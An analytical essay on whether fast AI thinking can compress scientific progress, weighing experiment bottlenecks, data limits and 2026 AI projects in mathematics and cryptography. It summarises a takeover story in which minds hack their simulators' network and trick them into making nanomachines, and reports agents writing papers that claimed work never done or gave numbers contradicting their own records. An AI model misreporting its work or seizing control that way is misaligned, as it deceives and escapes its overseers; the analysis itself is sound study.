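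In *Thinkism*, Kelly accepts that people could build a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, quite possibly before 2045. But he says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly is replying to a scenario in which a machine works out within hours how proteins fold and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that clever enough thinking alone can solve a problem.

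His main example is ageing. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading the whole scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Biologists have to collect that data through experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists likewise need a collider to find out what subatomic particles do. A simulation can run faster than the process it imitates, but somebody has to check it against the real process, which can't be sped up in the same way. Inventors also have to build prototypes and watch some of them fail.

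Kelly thinks AI would speed up discovery significantly and ask questions no human would ask. He denies only that the results would be instant. This amounts to rejecting the strong reading of step 3, that results depend on thinking alone.

His essay treats three objections as one: experiments take time, the data needed for an answer may not exist, and people often have to try an idea in the world to learn whether it works. These objections need different replies, because a quick experiment is no use if it measures the wrong thing, and a company with years of sales records may still not know whether anyone will buy its new product.

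### Ways to shorten a slow experiment

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimental work: running each experiment faster, learning more from it, running many at once, and choosing better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book.

Some proponents of the argument accept that, under Amdahl's law, a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they argue that fast thinkers would notice that tests were holding them up and would work on improving the tests.

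One way is to run the test on a computer. Engineers sometimes train robots purely in simulation, which works because they know the laws of motion and can write them into the program. Nobody has comparable equations for an ageing body, so a simulated one would mostly reflect its builders' assumptions. A reader of Kelly's essay replied that biologists and astrophysicists already experiment on "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that such experiments are a form of thinking. The models don't cover everything, as the reader admitted, but they cover more over time. *Think Twice* gives the example of large bridges, which engineers now design by routine calculation from known physical laws.

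A fast test can also stand in for a slow one, if the two agree. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1919, astronomers used an eclipse to test its prediction that the sun bends starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an eight-year wait, starting from Einstein's first prediction in 1911, although he published the finished theory in 1915. Anyone with satellites could have tested the theory's effect on clocks in less than a day.

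Ageing is a harder case. Amodei guesses that researchers most need a reliable biomarker, a bodily measurement that shows how far a person has aged. With one, they could judge a drug without waiting decades to see how long people live. But a new drug might improve the measurement without slowing ageing, and old records cannot rule this out because nobody in them took the drug. Medicine has already had trouble with quick tests of this kind. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

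Drug researchers already run many tests in parallel. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once. If each test takes a day, the machine does in one day what would take more than four years testing one compound at a time. But each test still takes a day, so if a chemist needs one result to choose the next compound, ten rounds take ten days however many machines the laboratory owns.

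Extra thought can also make a complicated test worth running. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated. A laboratory could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and mix one pool for each digit position, containing a little of every sample with a 1 in that position. The positive pools then show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, so ten simultaneous tests can replace 1,000 individual ones. If two samples are contaminated, their patterns overlap and the result may be ambiguous.

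Engineers who build space probes make a similar trade. Launches are so expensive that they plan for years, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments that they can later control from Earth. But even rich data have gaps, and more thought cannot reliably recover a distinction that the instrument never recorded. Amodei recalls that large-scale protein measurements he once collected did not show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.

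Better instruments are perhaps the most promising route. The planners of the Human Genome Project expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment. With that equipment from the start, they might have finished in a small fraction of the time. But somebody had to develop it first, and the project still took 13 years. Better instruments also help only when the instrument causes the delay. Even with a faster sequencer, researchers studying aging in mice would still have to wait for the mice to grow old.

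Finally, a designer can sometimes skip the test by preparing for every outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares report that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. This works when there are few possibilities and one device can accommodate them all. It would not work for deciding whether to give a patient a drug, because the patient cannot both take it and go without it.

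The historical evidence that research can speed up this way is modest. *Think Twice* guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster during the Second World War, which produced nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. Governments achieved this mainly with more money, more scientists and harder work. The example shows that experiments can run faster than usual, but turning years into days would require a speedup of several hundred times.

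### How much the existing data contain

The best reply to the objection about missing data is that people often have the data and fail to use them. *Think Twice* points out that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. Amodei notes that biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A fast enough thinker might have saved most of that time.

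However, these examples are known only in hindsight. Nobody can list the discoveries for which all the pieces are available today, or say what share of open problems they make up.

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in *That Alien Message*. His story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming brighter or dimmer. Every change carries one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and starts again ten years later. Scientists work out that each message is a picture of a world with five dimensions, and after three pictures they have a fairly good theory of its physics.

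The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who are running Earth as a simulation. The humans secretly study them, get onto their computer network, and trick one of them into mixing proteins that grow into nanomachines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans, which implies a speedup of about 60 billion times.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading hypothesis.

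He accepts that data limit what anyone can conclude. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one of about a million equally likely possibilities, and a photograph can contain millions of bits. *Think Twice* describes a study in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. That was enough because they already knew his face. Even a thousand years of study would not have helped them identify a stranger from such a picture.

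A bit helps only if the competing theories disagree about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this exact. For two theories A and B:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If theories A and B predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. More thought can still help by working out new predictions from a theory or by producing a better theory. But once the thinker knows exactly what A and B predict, and they agree on everything observed so far, only a new observation can provide evidence for one over the other.

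A computational physicist who writes as titotal applied this kind of reasoning to the apple. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly could reveal that it is a solid three-dimensional object. A third could suggest that it is accelerating, and a few more would make this nearly certain. Each later frame adds less, and none shows why the apple accelerates. A distant mass might be pulling it, the ground might exert a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

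Under Newton's theory, two apples also attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, gravity moves each of them a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The figure titotal gives is about ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either movement. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a balance that responded to tiny twists, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

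titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would consider the right theory probable, which is more than Yudkowsky wrote. The weaker claim may be true. The equations are short, and a machine with unlimited computing power could include them in a list of candidates. But the list would also contain many wrong theories that fit three frames equally well, and an engineer who had to choose one would need a measurement.

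Even in Yudkowsky's own story, thought does not fully replace data. Two theories about the first picture survive years of analysis by some of the best minds on the planet. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrive in just over two minutes, rule out one of them. The humans later learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers, so they also rely on experiments done by others.

The history of general relativity supports both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how little data Einstein used, and argue that careful thinkers could tell he was right before the 1919 eclipse because his theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein needed no new experiment because astronomers had already spent generations working with telescopes to find that oddity, which is about a hundredth of a degree per century.

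Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, draws a different lesson from the same case. He argues that Einstein had too little data to reach his theory by generalising from examples, and that language models cannot invent new starting assumptions. If he is right, those models fail step 1 for this kind of discovery, and faster hardware would not help them.

### Amodei's middle position

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay, Amodei rejects two extremes. He does not believe that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days, or that shortages of data and social obstacles would leave it with little to add. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots is not much use if there are no planes for them to fly. He lists five things that can similarly limit what intelligence achieves:

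- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace.
- **Missing data.** More intelligence may not help if nobody has made the relevant measurements.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.
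- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. The laws of physics are the main exception.

For biology, he predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, about a tenfold speedup. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which often come years later than they could have, and many begin as small projects without much funding. He thinks this suggests that biology lacks talent more than resources. This evidence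 is suggestive at best, since a scientist's repeated success may also come from the money and staff that the first success attracted.

Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both imply an average speedup of at least 100, but a single year leaves less time for work that needs several rounds in a row, each with a minimum length. If a treatment needs three attempts and each takes a year, the third result arrives after three years, however fast the researchers think. Laboratories could, however, work on hundreds of treatments during those three years. Amodei thus accepts much of what Kelly says about calendar time, while expecting far more to happen within it.

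Better treatments would also shorten the trials. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. He blames much of the usual delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and measuring so small a benefit takes many patients. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the benefit needs about a hundredth as many. A larger benefit does not help much when the outcome takes decades to observe. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year window without yet knowing it.

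Amodei's forecast assumes the same millions of fast AI copies as his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He therefore expects an enormous increase in thinking to produce a much smaller increase in the pace of progress in biology.

In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the underlying technology had advanced as he expected, give or take a year or two. That expectation was about how soon capable machines would arrive, while his doubt that 100 years of progress could fit into one rests on how long experiments take once the machines exist.

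### Learning from use

Kelly's remark that inventors need failures has since grown into an argument about how AI systems acquire skill. In the fullest version, *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that a data centre full of automated AI researchers could not make itself expert in most other fields, because nobody gets good at most things without practice and AI companies lack the data for it.

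For most jobs, he writes, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of people doing it. Training a model on those descriptions is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code online is the work itself.

Reed considers several replies. Models might learn from fewer examples, but that won't help where there are none. They might practise in simulations, but somebody has to judge whether they did well. Even in programming, automatic graders are a poor substitute for human judges. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. In business, some data do not exist until a company offers its product and customers decide whether they want it.

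A machine could also learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that researchers shut away in a data centre could develop a good method for this without a varied supply of real problems. This is a serious objection about how to build such a machine, but it has less force once one grants step 1, because a machine that matches a human researcher can already learn on the job. The remaining question is how soon it can find out from real-world results whether it was right.

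Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews psychological research on how people develop expertise. Chess masters, weather forecasters and mathematicians become reliable experts, while stock brokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts generally do not. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether the forecast was correct, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never find out. An analyst who thought a thousand times faster would not get feedback any sooner.

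Sotala does not conclude that people are close to the limit of what can be predicted from the available information. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, mostly without special knowledge of the subject. However, they got more out of the available information by thinking better rather than faster. Sotala considers it plausible that an AI system could become a major power within days or weeks.

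Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but believe the speed of human and organisational change will mostly determine how quickly society changes. In medicine, they accept that clinical trials may delay new drugs more than a shortage of ideas does. They then ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some trials and how regulators could change. They also cite Amodei's forecast as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks, but this is hard to reconcile with Amodei's discussion of trials and his list of limits.

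The three authors see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kapoor and others gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

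The test gave the agents six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each paper, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*. They ran hundreds of experiments, but settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when their method failed. They scored two out of six on one paper and one out of six on the other. They also left much of their time and computing power unused, so faster hardware would probably not have made them succeed. This evidence is limited because the test covered only two papers and used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Some outside experts also thought that tighter control software would fix part of the problem.

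A larger test had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on research directions supplied by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists had set. Another check found that 114 had integrity problems, most often claims about work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

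Both studies support the claim that agents do worse when their answers can't be checked automatically. Reed's argument depends on the further claim that using the agents in real laboratories would fix this, which neither study shows. Because the agents lacked a researcher's judgement, the results mainly count against step 1.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the time experiments take. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect even very fast minds to wait for some results. They differ over how many rounds of testing a problem would still need. Kelly thinks defeating ageing would require many generations of experiments on living things. *Think Twice* suggests a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. Even then, ten experiments lasting a year each would take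 ten years in sequence but only one year if run at the same time, so how much each depends on the last may matter more than their number.

It is harder to settle whether the existing data already hold the answer, because nobody can show that the literature contains a cure for ageing without finding it there. Past discoveries offer a partial test. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it would come up with general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes early attempts at such tests. One model trained on text from before 1900 generated the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it failed most of the time. Another, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, so later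 material may have slipped into its training data. If a model passed such a test without later material in its training data, that would show that thought alone could have produced that discovery earlier, but not that today's open problems are of the same kind.

The argument about feedback depends on whether skill carries over from one field to another. If a machine that has learned to do research in mathematics and programming can apply the same judgement to drug design, it might need only a few real trials to become good at it. Otherwise, it will start each new field as a novice and learn only as fast as that field produces results.

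## Observed projects in mathematics, cryptography and software

Computers can often check work in mathematics and programming within minutes. Projects in these fields involve almost no waiting for physical processes, so they are the fairest test of the claim that machines compress years into days. In 2026, AI agents finished several such projects in days or weeks, where people had spent, or planned to spend, years. Most of the gain that can be explained from the records came from many copies working at once rather than from faster individual thought.

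### Fermat's Last Theorem, formalised twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that a mathematician would skip as obvious.

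In August 2026, dozens of AI agents formalised a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and used about six billion output tokens. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which parts to do first, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost at $300,000 at list prices.

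The human comparison is a project at Imperial College London led by Kevin Buzzard, whose grant runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Five years divided by 11 days gives a compression ratio of 166. The ratio could be too low, because Buzzard's team plans to assume several deep results from the 1980s rather than complete a full proof in that time. It could also be too high, because the team writes general, readable code that others can reuse, and people review every change.

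The agents met a lower standard. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes Claude's own assessment that the proof would fail most of the mechanical entry rules of Mathlib, Lean's main library. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. The agents also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher's guidance. They used a third as many tokens as the first team, which would cost about $80,000 at list price, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a head start, because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

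### The classification of finite simple groups

Groups describe symmetry in mathematics, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that formalised the whole proof in 24 days, in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

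People did more to formalize the classification of finite simple groups than they did in the Fermat runs. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. The agents began with a blueprint based on 139 papers and books. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reports that the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

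The job also uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, the most serious in a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that one of the theorem's key claims was false and that the repair, made with two experts on the classification, required a new theorem.

It is hard to say how long people would have taken. One participant in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2024) thought it "hopeless trying to get humans to do it" because of the length. Even rewriting the proof for human readers is slow. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of mathematicians who were only part way through.

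The best guide is the formalisation of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is one part of the classification. Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished it in 2012 after six years, about 91 times as long as 24 days. The original paper on the theorem has 255 pages, so if formalisation time grew in proportion to length, the same team would have needed about 350 years for the whole classification, more than 5,000 times as long as 24 days. However, a larger team could have divided the work, and formalisers now have better tools.

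### An attack on HAWK

Experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model took 60 hours and used about $100,000 worth of tokens. Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) quotes one of the researcher's prompts, which asked for "proper research" and not "low hanging fruit".

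The bill suggests that many instances took part. One instance writing 110 tokens a second would produce about 24 million tokens in 60 hours. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens would cost roughly $1,000, or about $21,000 if the instance reread a long history at every step without caching. Mythos Preview may cost more per token, but probably not enough to explain the bill.

Two years is 292 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio is a poor estimate of the speedup. The reviewers had not found the attack after two years, so they might have needed much longer. But few of them can have worked on HAWK full time. If a specialist looking for this kind of weakness would have found it in a month, the ratio would be only 12.

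### A new proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether their solutions always stay smooth in three dimensions. In September, OpenAI proved that some do not, because a fluid's speed can become infinite in finite time.

OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them, according to its account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and check the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price. OpenAI executives put the actual cost in the "millions of dollars", according to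 Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The nearest human comparison is the work of the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who spent almost a year on related problems before a breakthrough on 15 August. A year is about 100 times as long as 88 hours. But there were two of them rather than 10,000, they also used AI heavily, and their problem was different.

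OpenAI may also have benefited from knowing that progress was possible. It began the effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI had also learned of the method he and Alpöge were using, and that OpenAI denies this. Even a rumour can save time, because a mathematician who knows that a problem has a solution is less likely to give up on a promising route.

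### Rebuilding video games

By October, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years per game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits agents because a computer can compare the rebuilt program with the original. In October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work.

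Those years do not give a usable ratio, because volunteers work in their spare time. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes an effort to formalise the prime number theorem, which concerns how prime numbers become rarer as they get larger. Software engineers with a few free hours at weekends made slow progress on it. Participants at a workshop then finished the remaining goals in five eight-hour days, by working together all day rather than by thinking faster.

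The table collects the ratios of human to machine calendar time.

| Project | Machine time | Human comparison | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | Five-year project with a narrower goal and a higher standard | About 170 |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | The same project, but the agents had a head start | About 1,500 |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Six years for one part, or 350 years scaled by page count | 90 to 5,000 |
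| HAWK | 60 hours | One month (assumed) to two years | 12 to 290 |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | Almost a year on related problems | About 100 |
| Video games | Varies | Years of spare time | No reliable figure |

### Separating speed from other causes

A compression ratio is not the speedup factor *s*. It also includes the effects of parallel copies, long hours and skill at the task.

Anthropic's log of the first Fermat run records agents correcting mistakes at 2:48 a.m. and checking statements at 3:13 a.m. Working without a break accounts for a factor of 4.4 in the ratio, and removing that factor lowers the ratio from 166 to 38.

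Token counts help to separate the effect of serial speed from that of running many copies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models write up to 30% faster than the previous versions. Since Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second, Fable 5.1 probably wrote about 80. If the research model ran at that speed, six billion tokens in 11 days would take about 80 agents writing without a break, which fits Anthropic's description of "dozens".

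A single agent would have needed 2.4 years to write the same text, about half the time the five-year project took. Working day and night would by itself give the agent a 4.4-fold advantage, so per hour worked it would have been slower than the human project, even though it writes 24 times as fast as a person's inner speech.

This is because the agents wrote the equivalent of 250 working years of inner speech. Some of that was extra work, proving results that Buzzard's team will assume, and some was waste, such as the repeated statements. A single agent might have repeated itself less, so 2.4 years is probably an overestimate. Still, the run gives no evidence that one copy alone could have compressed years of thought into days.

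The second run was 9.2 times faster than the first, and the causes can be estimated separately:

| Cause | Contribution to the 9.2-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Fewer tokens needed | 3 times |
| Faster writing by each agent | At most 1.3 times |
| More agents writing at once | At least 2.4 times |

The saving in tokens reflects both a better model and the head start, and it is impossible to tell from the two runs how much each contributed. The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first but wrote only about three times as fast. Each agent averaged 19 tokens a second, less than a fifth of what the model can produce. The agents presumably spent the rest of their time reading, running Lean and waiting for one another.

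If faster hardware had shortened only the writing, it would have saved just over five of the 28.7 hours. It could have saved more if agents often waited for others to finish thinking.

Faster hardware might have helped more with Navier–Stokes, where each of the 10,000 agents wrote about 41 tokens a second on average. If their model ran at about 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, they were writing about three quarters of the time.

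The Navier–Stokes record also limits how long any single line of thought could have been. In 88 hours, a model writing 54 to 110 tokens a second produces 17 to 35 million tokens, or nine to 17 months of human working time by the measure of inner speech. All the agents together wrote about 5,400 working years' worth. If the internal model ran at an ordinary speed, the agents solved the problem through a huge number of fairly short lines of thought.

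Copies can divide up the labour and also help each other by sharing findings. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared directory for exchanging findings while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A team of communicating agents succeeded as often as a group of independent agents four times its size. A team could also reliably solve a task that no agent could solve alone.

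However, independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress. Formalisation has an unusually clear measure, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Even so, Anthropic's early Fermat attempts failed when agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that shows which statements are still unproved and how they depend on one another. Without such tools, the parallelisation penalty can cancel the benefit of running extra copies.

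Skill is the hardest cause to isolate. On the tenth day of the first run, an agent took two hours and 16 minutes over a step that another agent had expected to take weeks. The agent attributed its speed mostly to a proof it had written days earlier, which already contained the hard part. This gain came from knowledge, and a slower machine with the same proof would have had it too. The estimate of "weeks" came from an agent, so it doesn't show how long a person would have needed.

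### Failed attempts and human checking

Companies announce successes more often than failures, so the ratios look better than they would for a typical attempt. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, and said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The 11-day figure for the first Fermat run is counted from the launch on Prove2Me, so it appears to exclude the earlier attempts, which supplied about 7% of the finished proof's non-boilerplate lines.

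OpenAI disclosed more about Navier–Stokes. It had tried all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens. Willison calculates that those tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price, more than twice the cost of the Navier–Stokes tokens alone. An estimate of a breakthrough's cost should include the problems that the laboratory tried without success.

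Formalising a known proof is also a different task from finding one. The Fermat agents could follow a published route, but Wiles had to discover his. Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result. The two Fermat ratios therefore apply to translation and checking. Only the Navier–Stokes and HAWK cases are mainly about discovery, and they have the weakest human comparisons.

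Automatic checking can remove some of the delay in mathematics. In 1993, two months into the checking of Wiles's first proof, a reviewer found a gap that Wiles needed about a year to repair. The formal check for Navier–Stokes took 17 hours. But checking has its own delays, which faster thinking does not shorten. Compiling the first Fermat proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and Anthropic's team spent two days on its main rechecks after the agents finished.

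People determine how quickly the results become useful. Mathlib had more than 2,600 proposed changes open in mid-2026, and its rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. The proofs also need upkeep. After one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the Fermat proof files needed individual repairs.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding. Anthropic published its first Fermat proof without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. A mathematician reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost two years to finish it.

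## Models and measurements of faster AI research

Forecasts of very fast progress usually start with AI research, because its results can make the next machines better researchers. AI experiments are computer programs, so they avoid most of the physical delays Kelly had in mind. But the programs run on scarce and expensive chips, and a large training run can take weeks or months however fast the researchers think. In 2025, two forecasters guessed that a huge staff of fast automated researchers would speed up progress by a factor of about 20. Measurements from 2026 range from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

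### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland ask how much an AI company would lose if its staff had far less time to think. They use the answer to judge how much the company would gain if its staff had far more. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Lifland co-wrote AI 2027.

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now and has one year to improve its algorithms. SlowCorp has one week and a smaller, weaker staff. AutomatedCorp has 50 years and a large staff of the highest quality. All three get the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip.

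| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median of a leading AI company | A leading AI company that has hired rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

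AutomatedCorp represents a company whose automated researchers work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year, so its 50 years are subjective. That company would own 10 million chips, like NormalCorp, but each chip would do only a fiftieth as much work in a subjective year as in a calendar year. The table expresses this as 200,000 chips running for 50 years.

Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp would then speed up progress at least tenfold. That step multiplies the available time by 50 and the staff by five, while the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies both by 50. He concludes that the second step should also speed up progress by a factor of at least about ten, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to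 make much slower progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only a little faster, has to explain the difference.

At 20 times the normal pace, a year of progress in algorithms would take 18 days, so years would shrink to weeks rather than days. Speed is only one cause, because AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many researchers, and they are better.

Greenblatt's estimate of a 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which leaves about 17. It also includes gains from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker, quicker models, so the implied speed of thought is below 17. Ordinary AI services in late 2026 already generate text 16 to 33 times as fast as inner speech.

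The figures for speed and number of copies are essentially those AI 2027 gives for when its automated researchers become superhuman. Greenblatt reaches similar numbers himself by assuming that the company uses a fifth of its computing power to run the researchers, which gives each one ten H100s. Erdil's simplified formula implies that ten H100s could run a model with 70 billion weights at about 180 tokens a second, or 54 times the pace of inner speech. The speed is therefore realistic for a model of that size. Assuming that such a small model could match the best human researchers is bolder, but Greenblatt expects better algorithms to make this possible. He acknowledges that the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower if they need long chains of reasoning.

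### Losing speed and gaining speed

The comparison depends on the two steps being roughly symmetric. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons they might not be and adjust the numbers for some of them.

To allow for the parallelisation penalty, the post cuts SlowCorp's staff only fivefold and raises AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. This amounts to assuming that output grows as the number of staff to the power 0.7 at the lower end and 0.3 at the upper end.

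People also need time to get started on research, so they may achieve more than 52 times as much in a year as in a week. The post suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. Fifty years might have a similar advantage over one year, but Greenblatt expects the effect to be smaller.

SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp mainly replaces average researchers with excellent ones. If a few outstanding people produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp's loss would be larger than AutomatedCorp's gain.

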